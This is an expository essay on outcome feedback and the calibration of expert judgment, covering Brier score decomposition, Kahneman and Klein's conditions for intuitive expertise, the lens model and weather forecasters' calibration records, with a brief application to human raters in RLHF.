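# Outcome feedback and the calibration of expert intuition

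## What calibration is and what counts as feedback

A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% can check the next day whether it rained. A person paid by an AI company to judge a chatbot's answers gets no such feedback. If she approves a wrong answer about a drug interaction or a point of tax law, nobody tells her later, so she gains experience without learning whether her judgments were correct.

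Outcome feedback is learning what happened in a case one has judged. Psychologists and meteorologists have long asked how much of it a professional needs before her probability judgments can be trusted. According to *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the answer depends on how predictable her environment is and whether she has had a chance to learn its regularities. Evaluating that claim requires a way to measure how good a person's probability judgments are.

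### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for the US Defense Department's research agency, define a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true statements among all those she gives the same probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the statements she calls 80% likely should turn out true. She is overconfident if only 70% do and underconfident if 95% do.

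A single case can hardly ever show bad calibration. Someone who gives a statement a 70% chance and then finds it false may still be well calibrated, since 30% of such statements should be false. But if she gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, she is badly calibrated (the numbers are from the same review). So even the forecaster with her rain gauge can't judge her calibration from one morning's reading, and somebody has to record her forecasts and their outcomes over many days.

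People are overconfident across a set of judgments when their average stated confidence is higher than the share of judgments that prove right. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed, with weather forecasters the main exception. Its size depends partly on how hard the questions are, which makes it difficult to compare professions. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that people in earlier experiments looked overconfident on questions they got right 50 to 70% of the time and underconfident on those they got right 80 to 100% of the time. In one of those experiments, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European from American handwriting. The trained group got 71% right, against 51% for the untrained group, and its calibration scores also improved. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the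 better calibration to the task having become easier, not to the trainees having become better at judging their own certainty.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that happen than to the cases that do not. Stone and Opel retell a hypothetical example of a doctor who puts the chance of a boy at 50% for every birth. About half of newborns are boys, so his calibration is perfect, but his forecasts are useless because they are the same for boys and girls. A second doctor might say 100% for some births and 0% for others and often be wrong in both groups, yet have many more boys in the first group than in the second. His forecasts are badly overconfident, but they are more useful to a parent who wants to know whether to expect a boy or a girl.

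### Reading a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, researchers collect many probability judgments whose answers are known or soon will be, and group them by stated probability (60% to 69%, for example). For each group, they plot the share that came true against the average stated probability. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The height of the points shows discrimination, which is how well the judge separates the cases. The further the points spread above and below the event's overall rate, the better the discrimination. The first doctor has a single point on the diagonal, while the second doctor's points lie well off it, on a line that is too flat.

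Overconfidence looks different on a calibration plot depending on how the researcher asks the question. If people choose between two answers and then say how sure they are, the scale runs from 50% to 100%, and overconfidence puts the points below the diagonal. If they give the probability of a named event, the scale runs from 0 to 100%, and overconfidence makes the line flatter than the diagonal, so events called 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time and events called 10% likely happen more than 10% of the time.

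The grouping step is less reliable than it looks. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, took one statistical method's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in summer 2016 and sorted them into nine, ten and eleven equal bins. The three diagrams look drastically different. The paper proposes letting an algorithm choose the bins that fit best, requiring only that the curve never falls as the stated probability rises. For the European weather centre's ensemble system, the algorithm put all forecasts between about 40% and 81% into one bin, where it rained 48% of the time.

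Luck also moves the points on a calibration curve. If a perfectly calibrated judge says 90% ten times, she will still be right seven times or fewer in about 7% of such runs. If she says 90% a hundred times, seventy or fewer hits would be close to impossible. (Both figures assume that the cases are independent.) Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. A published curve is hard to interpret without such a band, or at least the number of judgments behind each point. Researchers often get around small numbers by pooling many people's judgments, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the quiz has only a few items. If one item asks whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, that question alone can make everybody look overconfident.

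### The Brier score and its three parts

Researchers also want a single number. The usual one is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Code the outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between the stated probability p and y, square it, and average over all N forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 100% or 0% and is always right scores 0, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes.

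Two people can reach the same Brier score for quite different reasons, which is why Allan Murphy split it in 1973 into three terms. In the notation that follows, which simplifies that of Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, n is the number of times the forecaster used a particular probability p, f is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and b is the base rate, the share over all cases:

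- Reliability = Σ (n/N) × (f − p)², summed over the different probabilities she used
- Resolution = Σ (n/N) × (f − b)², summed the same way
- Uncertainty = b × (1 − b)
- Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster makes 200 forecasts. She gives 100 of the events a 90% chance, and 70 of them happen. She gives the other 100 a 30% chance, and 30 happen. So 100 of the 200 events happen, and the base rate is 0.5.

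Reliability measures how far her forecasts are from how often the events happened, so lower is better, despite the name. Her 90% forecasts are off by 0.2 and her 30% forecasts are exactly right, so reliability is half of 0.2² plus half of zero, or 0.02. Resolution measures how well she separates more likely events from less likely ones. Events in her two groups happened 70% and 30% of the time, each 0.2 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. Uncertainty measures how hard the events were to predict from the base rate alone, and she can't affect it. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no event. Her Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.23.

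Calculating the score directly gives the same result. Her 90% forecasts average 0.25 and her 30% forecasts average 0.21, so the mean is 0.23. On the half of the cases where she felt surest, she therefore scored no better than if she had forecast 50% every time. She did know something about those cases, but she overstated it enough to lose the whole benefit.

Changing what she says, while leaving her sorting of the cases alone, shows what each term does:

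| Probabilities stated for the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% (as issued) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 70% and 30% (corrected) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 100% and 30% (more extreme) | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.255 |
| 50% for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Siegert's *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the plainest reading of the terms, as differences between rows like these. Reliability is how much the forecaster's score would improve if she replaced each of her numbers with the frequency that actually followed it (0.23 − 0.21). Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate alone (0.25 − 0.21). The paper counts a forecast as useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, so that its score is lower than the uncertainty. Her forecasts meet this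 criterion, but they would have failed it if she had said 100% where she said 90%, even with the same knowledge of the cases.

Reliability and resolution also differ in how one can improve them. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking forecasts at weather centres in the United States and Australia, point out that a statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with this forecaster's record can read her "90%" as 70% from now on. To improve her resolution, she would have to learn something new about the events. Correcting reliability still requires a record of outcomes, so nobody can do it if the outcomes of a judge's cases never become known.

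People who choose between two answers, as raters of AI systems do, are not judging a repeated event like rain, so a base rate for "the first answer was better" means little. The usual solution, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, is to score only the confidence in the chosen answer. The uncertainty term then becomes c × (1 − c), where c is the share of choices that were right, so it now depends on how much the judge knows. The 200 forecasts can be converted to this form, because a 30% chance that something happens is 70% confidence that it will not. After conversion, the forecaster's average confidence was 80%. She was right 140 times out of 200, or 70%, so she was overconfident by 10 percentage points over the whole set.

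### Kinds of feedback

This forecaster could receive three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback would show her only whether each event happened. Calibration feedback would be a tally of how often events happened at each probability she gave, such as "when you said 90%, it happened 70% of the time". Cognitive feedback would show her how strongly each clue she uses relates to the event and how much weight she has been giving it.

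Outcome feedback and calibration feedback are easy to confuse because a calibration tally is built from outcomes. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoğlu, 1995) distinguished them in an experiment with business students in Ankara, who each week assigned probabilities to six ranges of price change for each of 34 Turkish stocks. One group got last Friday's closing prices marked on a chart. A second group also got the actual price change, written beside the probabilities each student had given. A third got all of that plus a calibration score, an overall accuracy score and, for each range, the student's average forecast next to the share of stocks whose price change was in that range. The closing prices were already in the newspapers, and the second and third groups got the same information with more and more of the recording and calculation done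 for them.

Keeping track of forecasts and their outcomes seems to matter. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found that calibration feedback improved their subjects' calibration in a single step, while simple outcome feedback had very little effect. This fits the arithmetic above. When a forecaster says 90% and is wrong, she can assume this was the one time in ten. To find out that she is wrong closer to one time in three, she would have to remember what she said on a hundred occasions.

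*Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) divides cognitive feedback into information about the task (how the clues relate to the outcome), information about the judge (how she has been using the clues) and information about how well the two match. When 133 undergraduates predicted the wins of baseball teams, information about the task improved their predictions, and information about their own habits added nothing. Stone and Opel call domain knowledge about the task, such as the fact that a high fever goes with pneumonia, environmental feedback. In their experiment on judgments about art history, environmental feedback improved discrimination but increased overconfidence, while performance feedback reduced overconfidence and left discrimination unchanged. Whether feedback helps therefore depends on the kind of feedback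 and on whether the aim is better calibration or better discrimination.

### How feedback fails

Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgment, coined the term "wicked" for learning environments whose feedback is missing, poor or misleading. In a "kind" environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it links each outcome to the right judgment. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) restate the distinction in terms of how well the cases a person learns from match the cases she will have to judge.

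The simplest failure is that no outcome arrives, which is the rater's situation. The outcome can also arrive late. A doctor who estimates a patient's chance of living five years will have seen hundreds of other patients by the time she could know, and may have moved to another hospital. Or the outcome can be ambiguous, as when a merger does well in a year in which the whole industry did well. Collins's *Expertise*, a set of course notes on judgment, describes the feedback in many professions as "delayed, sparse and ambiguous". These faults slow or prevent learning, but a judge can at least notice that she lacks information.

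Selective feedback is harder to notice. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who hires on a test score. He sees how the people he hired perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have done. His experience seems rich, but he could plot only the right-hand end of his calibration curve. He could look well calibrated there while turning away excellent people, and twenty more years of hiring by the same rule would not show him the mistake. Hogarth and colleagues add that it is unclear how people should correct for missing cases even when they know about them, and that people commonly default to treating what they have seen as typical.

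Some judgments bring about their own confirmation. The same manager might give his favoured recruits the best mentors and then see them do well. Hogarth and colleagues take their worst case from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A physician in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He went from bed to bed feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his hands were carrying the disease. His feedback was prompt, clear and complete. His calibration curve would have lain on the diagonal, and his Brier score would have been close to zero. A good record is therefore evidence of good judgment only if the judge did not produce the outcomes herself, and none of the measures above can show whether she did.

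### What happens to a rater's judgments

A rater's mistakes affect more than her own next decision, because AI companies train their models on her choices. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, she reads a request and two answers written by the model, and marks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that those raters preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected. The gap between two scores commonly represents the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. In the reinforcement learning step, the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The feedback in the method's name goes from the rater to the model. The method doesn't require outcome feedback, which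 would tell the rater whether her choices were right. For some tasks, such as sums or code with tests, a program can check the answer, and developers can train on the result instead. For other tasks, they train on the rater's approval, usually recorded as a choice without a probability. If she is 90% sure of each of a hundred choices and 30 are wrong, the reward model is trained on all hundred labels, with nothing to identify the wrong ones.

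## Theories of when experience produces sound intuition

Developers who train a model on a rater's choices depend on her judgment, so it matters how people learn to judge well. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, worked on that question together for several years and published their answer in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*. They had expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

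### What Kahneman and Klein each brought

Klein came from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in their ordinary working conditions. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews and found that most considered only one option, though the researchers had expected commanders short of time to compare two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan or moved on to another. Other researchers in this tradition studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but by asking them about particular infants, the researchers compiled a list of signs, some of them new to the medical literature.

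Kahneman came from the heuristics and biases school, which studies mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. It is one man's recollection, but it counts against the idea that a record of past results will cure overconfidence, because he had that record and understood it.

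The two schools also measured experts against different standards. Klein's colleagues usually compared a professional with the best people in her field, often relying on her peers' opinions. Kahneman's compared her with a formula's best prediction from the same information. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, mostly involving clinical psychologists, and the formula was more accurate in almost all of them. An experienced clinician can do better than novices but worse than a formula, so one school could call her an expert while the other called her judgment poor, without either being wrong about the facts.

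### Intuition as recognition

Both authors accept a definition from Herbert Simon, who studied chess players: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse recognises a sick infant in much the same way as she notices that a friend is tired. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces.

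Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe two experiments that support this view. Chase and Simon let players look briefly at a chessboard and then asked them to recall it. Masters recalled positions from real games better than novices did, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. In the other experiment, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of every feature visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better if they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, presumably because they had learned which features to ignore and the list drew their attention back to those features.

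If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only when the situation contains cues that indicate the answer and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if identifiable cues have stable relationships to the events that follow. The judge need not be able to name the cues. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an infant with an infection probably shows some sign before the obvious symptoms appear. If public information about a company predicted a rise in its share price, investors would already have bought the shares. Kahneman and Klein therefore conclude that stock picking takes place in an environment of roughly zero validity, and they say the same of long-term political forecasting.

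High validity doesn't require certainty, which is why they count bridge and poker as high-validity games. Skill in these games means recognising good bets, some of which will lose. Suppose a bridge player and her partner hold eight cards of a suit. Their opponents' five cards will split three and two about 68% of the time, so a player who relies on that split will be wrong on nearly a third of such deals. Over many deals she will still beat a player who doesn't know the odds, and the odds will be the same next year.

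The opportunity to learn has two parts, prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Rapid feedback helps because the judge still remembers what she noticed and why she made her decision. Clear feedback helps because she could take an ambiguous result as proof she was right. How much practice she needs depends on the task. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while a common estimate for becoming a chess master is 10,000 hours of practice. Larrick and Feiler point out that some grandmasters needed only 3,000, and that researchers arrived at the larger figure by counting the hours of people who had already succeeded. That figure may therefore describe gifted people better than average ones.

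Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied elite performers, gave practice a much larger role. He argued that top performance comes from deliberate practice, which is designed to stretch a particular skill, and he rejected any direct role for talent. Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) report that in recent meta-analyses deliberate practice accounts for a sizeable share of the differences in performance, but less than half. Kahneman and Klein allow for talent, so in their account even someone with valid cues and good feedback may never become an expert.

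People also learn from feedback that others received, which Larrick and Feiler call collective learning. A medical student starts from the results of thousands of studies, and people learn from others which mushrooms are poisonous. This makes the learning condition much easier to meet. A pharmacist who rates a chatbot's answers about drug interactions never learns how those answers turned out, but she uses knowledge that other people have tested against outcomes. Larrick and Feiler add that students also need to practise applying textbook knowledge and have someone correct them.

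### Why confidence is a poor guide

People who lack skill still have intuitions, and these feel the same as skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, and so did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, although checking the answer takes a few seconds.

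Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality. Three references for a job applicant that all repeat one former manager's opinion are very consistent, but they contain little more information than one reference. Koriat (2008) reached a related conclusion from experiments, arguing that people cannot directly tell whether an answer is right, and that their confidence is accurate only as long as most of their answers are correct. When a question misleads most people, as the one about the price of the ball does, they are confident in the wrong answer.

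Confidence is also misleading when a person is skilled at some tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging a company's commercial prospects, but that skill doesn't help in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Larrick and Feiler similarly argue that experts can set a fair points margin for a football game but cannot reliably predict which team will beat it. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) argues for assessing experts on the specific tasks they perform.

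Kahneman thinks fractionated expertise partly explains the illusion of validity. Analysts and psychotherapists get ample feedback on their short-term judgments and become rightly confident about them. They then make long-term judgments with the same confidence, though they rarely learn how those turn out. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their field, and Klein and Kahneman suggest this is partly because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes.

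### Shanteau's professions and Hogarth's wicked environments

Kahneman and Klein say that others, including the psychologist James Shanteau, anticipated much of this. In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who found flawed judgment had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found impressive skill had mostly studied static subjects, such as physics. His theory includes the expert's knowledge, personality, thinking skills and strategies, but he emphasized the task.

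In the evidence he reviewed, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. He then looked for features of the work that separated good performance from bad, including these:

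| Good performance more likely | Poor performance more likely |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | The thing judged keeps changing |
| Decisions about objects | Decisions about behaviour |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| Repeated tasks | One-off tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts |
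| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Shanteau chose these features from the same professions they are supposed to explain, so the match summarizes the evidence but doesn't test the theory. The features also tend to occur together. Grain inspectors have repeated tasks, static objects and predictable problems, while psychiatrists have none of these, so comparing the two professions can't isolate the effect of feedback. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, still explain differences in skill between fields by task characteristics.

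Shanteau treated feedback as something a profession has or lacks. Hogarth added that feedback can be plentiful but misleading, and called environments where this happens wicked. A physician who spread typhoid with his own hands met Kahneman and Klein's stated condition for learning, and the cue he relied on did predict the disease. Kahneman and Klein handle his case by making an exception for wicked environments, which amounts to a further condition that the judge's own actions must not produce the pattern the judge learns.

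Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer's later version compares the setting where a person learns with the setting where she uses what she learned, so it covers a wider range of failures. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who meet a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel. Even if the firefighters have learned from hundreds of fires with excellent feedback, they may be wrong about this one because none of the earlier buildings were like it. On this view, an environment is kind only to someone who has learned from similar cases.

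### Measuring validity with the lens model

None of this gives a number for how valid an environment is. Psychologists get one from the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik's work in the mid-twentieth century. They take a set of cases and record the cues for each case as numbers, along with the judgment and the outcome. They then fit two regressions, formulas that give each cue a weight and add up the results. One predicts the outcomes from the cues and the other predicts the judgments from the same cues. The lens model equation connects them:

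r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula's predictions of them. It shows how predictable the environment is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between her judgments and the formula's predictions of those judgments. It shows how consistently she uses the cues.
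- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It shows how well her weighting of the cues matches the weighting that works.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if she picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as a cue nobody recorded.

The equation follows from splitting each outcome and each judgment into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. In a regression the remainder is uncorrelated with the cues, so judgments and outcomes can correlate in only two ways. The first term comes from the correlation between the predicted parts, and the second from the correlation between the remainders.

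Suppose Re is 0.6, G is 0.9, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.43. The table changes one thing at a time:

| Judge and environment | G | Re | Rs | C | Accuracy r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Perfectly consistent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Perfectly consistent, with ideal weights | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Starting case, plus unrecorded cues | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
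| Starting case in a less predictable environment | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.14 |

The second row accounts for a result that Kahneman and Klein describe. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician used the test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. A formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, so it reflects the clinician's knowledge without the inconsistency. The fourth row shows that this should fail when a clinician notices enough that the scores leave out, because she can then be more accurate than her formula.

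The word "validity" is ambiguous, because Re in the equation measures the strength of the relationship between cues and outcomes, while Kahneman and Klein's definition stresses its stability. In bridge, the result of a single deal may be only moderately predictable, but the relationships never change and players see thousands of deals. Weaker cues take more cases to learn. By a common rule of thumb, a cue that correlates 0.6 with the outcome stands out from chance after about a dozen recorded cases, while one that correlates 0.1 needs about 400. Few people could keep track of 400 cases in their heads, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that statistical methods find weak cues better than people do.

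Accuracy in this sense differs from calibration. If r is 0.43 and the judge thinks a candidate is two standard deviations above average, her best prediction is that he will be 0.86 standard deviations above. People tend to skip this correction. Kahneman and his colleagues told people that a student, Julie, could read fluently at four and asked them to guess her university grades. Most guessed grades as exceptional as her early reading. A judge who skips the correction is overconfident even if she ranks the candidates as well as the cues allow.

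A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart, like a doctor who gives every birth a 50% chance of being a boy. An environment's validity limits the resolution component of the Brier score but not the reliability component. So Kahneman and Klein's two conditions explain who can tell cases apart, but don't fully explain whose stated probabilities will match how often events occur.

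### Keren's two processes

Gideon Keren, whose study of bridge players found excellent calibration among experienced players, dealt more directly with stated probabilities. He divided probability judgment into two processes, forming a feeling of certainty from the evidence and then turning that feeling into a number. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. A surgeon may be right to feel surer about one patient than another, yet say 95% when 75% would fit her record.

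Poor resolution and poor reliability need different remedies. An expert would improve her resolution by gaining a more accurate feeling of certainty, and her reliability by adjusting the probabilities she states to match how often she is right. Benson and Önkal's forecasters improved in a single step after getting calibration feedback, so they seem to have adjusted their probabilities rather than learned new cues.

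Keren also argued that feedback teaches only when the cases are related. Learning from a quiz that potatoes come from Bolivia and not Ireland won't help someone with the next question, about the length of a river, whereas a bridge player's next deal has the same 52 cards and often the same partner. This would explain why long experience of varied questions may teach little. A rater who moves from a tax question to a poem to a piece of code is more like the quiz taker than the bridge player. But the argument seems stronger for the feeling of certainty than for the probability a person states, because every quiz question uses the same scale from 50% to 100%. A person who is right only 70% of the time when she says 90% could learn that from questions with nothing else in common.

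Nobody has a good test for whether two cases are related. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* (Robinson et al., 2022) criticises an established laboratory method of assessing experts for lacking a theory of how to judge whether problems are similar in real conditions, where both context and content vary. The same criticism applies to Keren's argument and to Hogarth's matching of settings. Without an independent measure of similarity, one can easily decide after a failure that the cases must have been different.

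### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

Kahneman and Klein agreed that nobody should act on a gut feeling without checking it, unless there is no time. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, they disagreed about decisions such as mergers and entering new markets. Klein thought that these fall short of high validity but have enough structure for executives to learn something useful from their intuitions. Kahneman was warier of intuition about any problem that is nearly unique. They disagreed partly about how predictable the outcomes of such decisions are (Re), and neither gave a measurement. They also disagreed about learning, because an executive who makes a handful of acquisitions in a career gets very little practice, however predictable acquisitions are.

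Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive work in predictable conditions, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, but trusts them less in ambiguous situations, where somebody has to judge whether a condition on the list applies. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in ambiguous situations, because a checklist may keep them from becoming overconfident. He advises people to gather the information first and delay forming an intuition as long as possible. Klein worries that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights.

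Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas clearly beat people when validity is very low, because people miss weak cues and apply them inconsistently, and when it is very high, because people's attention lapses. That leaves moderate validity as the best setting for human expertise. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* similarly proposes that the gap between experts and novices should be widest for moderately structured problems. In an experiment with such a problem, experts used fewer but more informative cues than novices and were both more accurate and more confident.

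### Medicine and the evidence that would count against the account

Kahneman and Klein say that medicine, like firefighting, is practiced in an environment of "fairly high validity". Yet many clinicians state probabilities that don't match what happens to their patients. If both are true, validity alone can't explain the poor calibration, and limited feedback may be part of the reason. Larrick and Feiler point out that an emergency doctor sees the immediate result of a treatment but seldom the long-term result, which also depends on later treatment and on what the patient does.

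Another possibility is that medicine is too broad a category. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The formulas had some of their largest leads in diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' success mainly to low validity. So either those diagnoses are much less predictable than medicine in general, or doctors are failing to learn available cues, which would be a problem for the account.

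People have also failed to learn in other apparently good conditions. Collins describes an experiment in which Ball and colleagues gave 72 MBA students 20 rounds of a bidding problem and showed them the result each time. In the standard version, a company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder. The owner knows the value and accepts any bid that covers it. If the owner accepts a bid of $60, the company is worth on average $30 to the owner and $45 to the bidder, who therefore loses $15 on average. The best bid is zero, and only 5 of the 72 students learned this. Collins takes the experiment as a sign that expertise may not develop even when the conditions for it hold. It is a weak counterexample, though, because 20 rounds is hardly prolonged practice. The feedback was also noisy, though quick, because a third of accepted bids make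 a profit.

Kahneman and Klein report that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to a player's looks. They treat this as a bias, but by their rule, long practice with valid cues should have corrected it unless the scouts' feedback was worse than it seems.

People who judge new cases well without any feedback would also count against the account, unless they had learned from other people's feedback in their training. Clear examples are hard to find among professionals because their training may have included such lessons.

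The account also risks being circular. When Philip Tetlock found that political experts predicted distant events no better than newspaper readers did, Kahneman and Klein took the experts' consistent failure as a sign that the events were unpredictable. If failure is the evidence for low validity, no group of failing experts can contradict the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating Re from a formula's success on new cases, without looking at the experts. But the estimate is only a minimum, since a formula can't use cues that nobody recorded, such as those the nurses noticed before researchers wrote them down. If judges are skilled but the estimated Re is low, the list of cues may just be incomplete. Experts who do badly despite a high Re, good feedback and long practice would be much stronger evidence against the account.

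To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give two groups of judges the same cases and show the outcomes to only one group. If both groups ended up equally skilled after long practice, the learning condition would be wrong, at least for that task. Kahneman and Klein don't say how much practice would be enough for such a test.

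## Calibration records of weather forecasters and bridge players

An experiment that withheld results from half of a profession would take years, and few employers would allow it, so researchers have studied people whose work already gives them quick, clear results, mainly weather forecasters and bridge players. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists meteorologists and professional bridge players as well calibrated in their own fields, as illustrations of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise. It also lists racetrack bookmakers, citing a 2003 study by Bruce and Johnson. The records of the forecasters and bridge players are more mixed than that summary suggests.

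### Early rain forecasts

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 weather predictions, each with a weight showing how sure he was. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the predictions he considered almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, the "normal" ones 93.8% and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. He could tell his better forecasts from his worse ones, but he stated no probabilities, so nobody can say whether he was calibrated.

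The first American forecasters to state probabilities had mixed results. In 1951 eight of them in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts, and their probabilities were too high across most of the range. A 1962 study of 4,138 rain forecasts found overconfidence at both ends of the scale. Rain fell less often than forecast after high probabilities and more often after low ones. A 1958 collection of 12,635 forecasts of wind, cloud, thunderstorms and other events was better calibrated.

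In 1965 the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began giving the public probabilities of rain nationwide, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). The strongest evidence for forecasters' calibration comes from the Bureau's records for April 1967 to March 1968, which Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce. Each calibration curve is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the period right after the forecast and 5 points for the period two later.

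The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave Lichtenstein and colleagues two reasons why these curves were better than earlier ones. Forecasters had gained experience with probabilities, and these forecasts were made on the job, whereas some of the earlier ones came from experiments or concerned events that forecasters don't usually put probabilities on.

### How a forecaster arrives at a probability

In *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973), Murphy and Robert Winkler studied weather forecasters at work. The forecasters looked at many sources of information and then formed a probability intuitively. The order in which they looked at the sources and the importance they gave each one varied with the forecaster and the weather.

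One source was PEATMOS, a computer forecast. It combined a mathematical model of the atmosphere with statistics on how often it had rained when the model gave a particular output, such as 80% relative humidity. So the forecasters could see a probability that already took past outcomes into account. If they mostly copied it, their calibration would be weak evidence about their own judgment.

Murphy and Winkler recruited nine experienced forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle for the winter of 1972–73. Each time they were on public duty, the forecasters looked at everything except PEATMOS and wrote down their probabilities of rain or snow, then looked at PEATMOS and wrote down their final probabilities. They did this for several places and for three periods, such as today, tonight and tomorrow, so they could learn every result within a couple of days.

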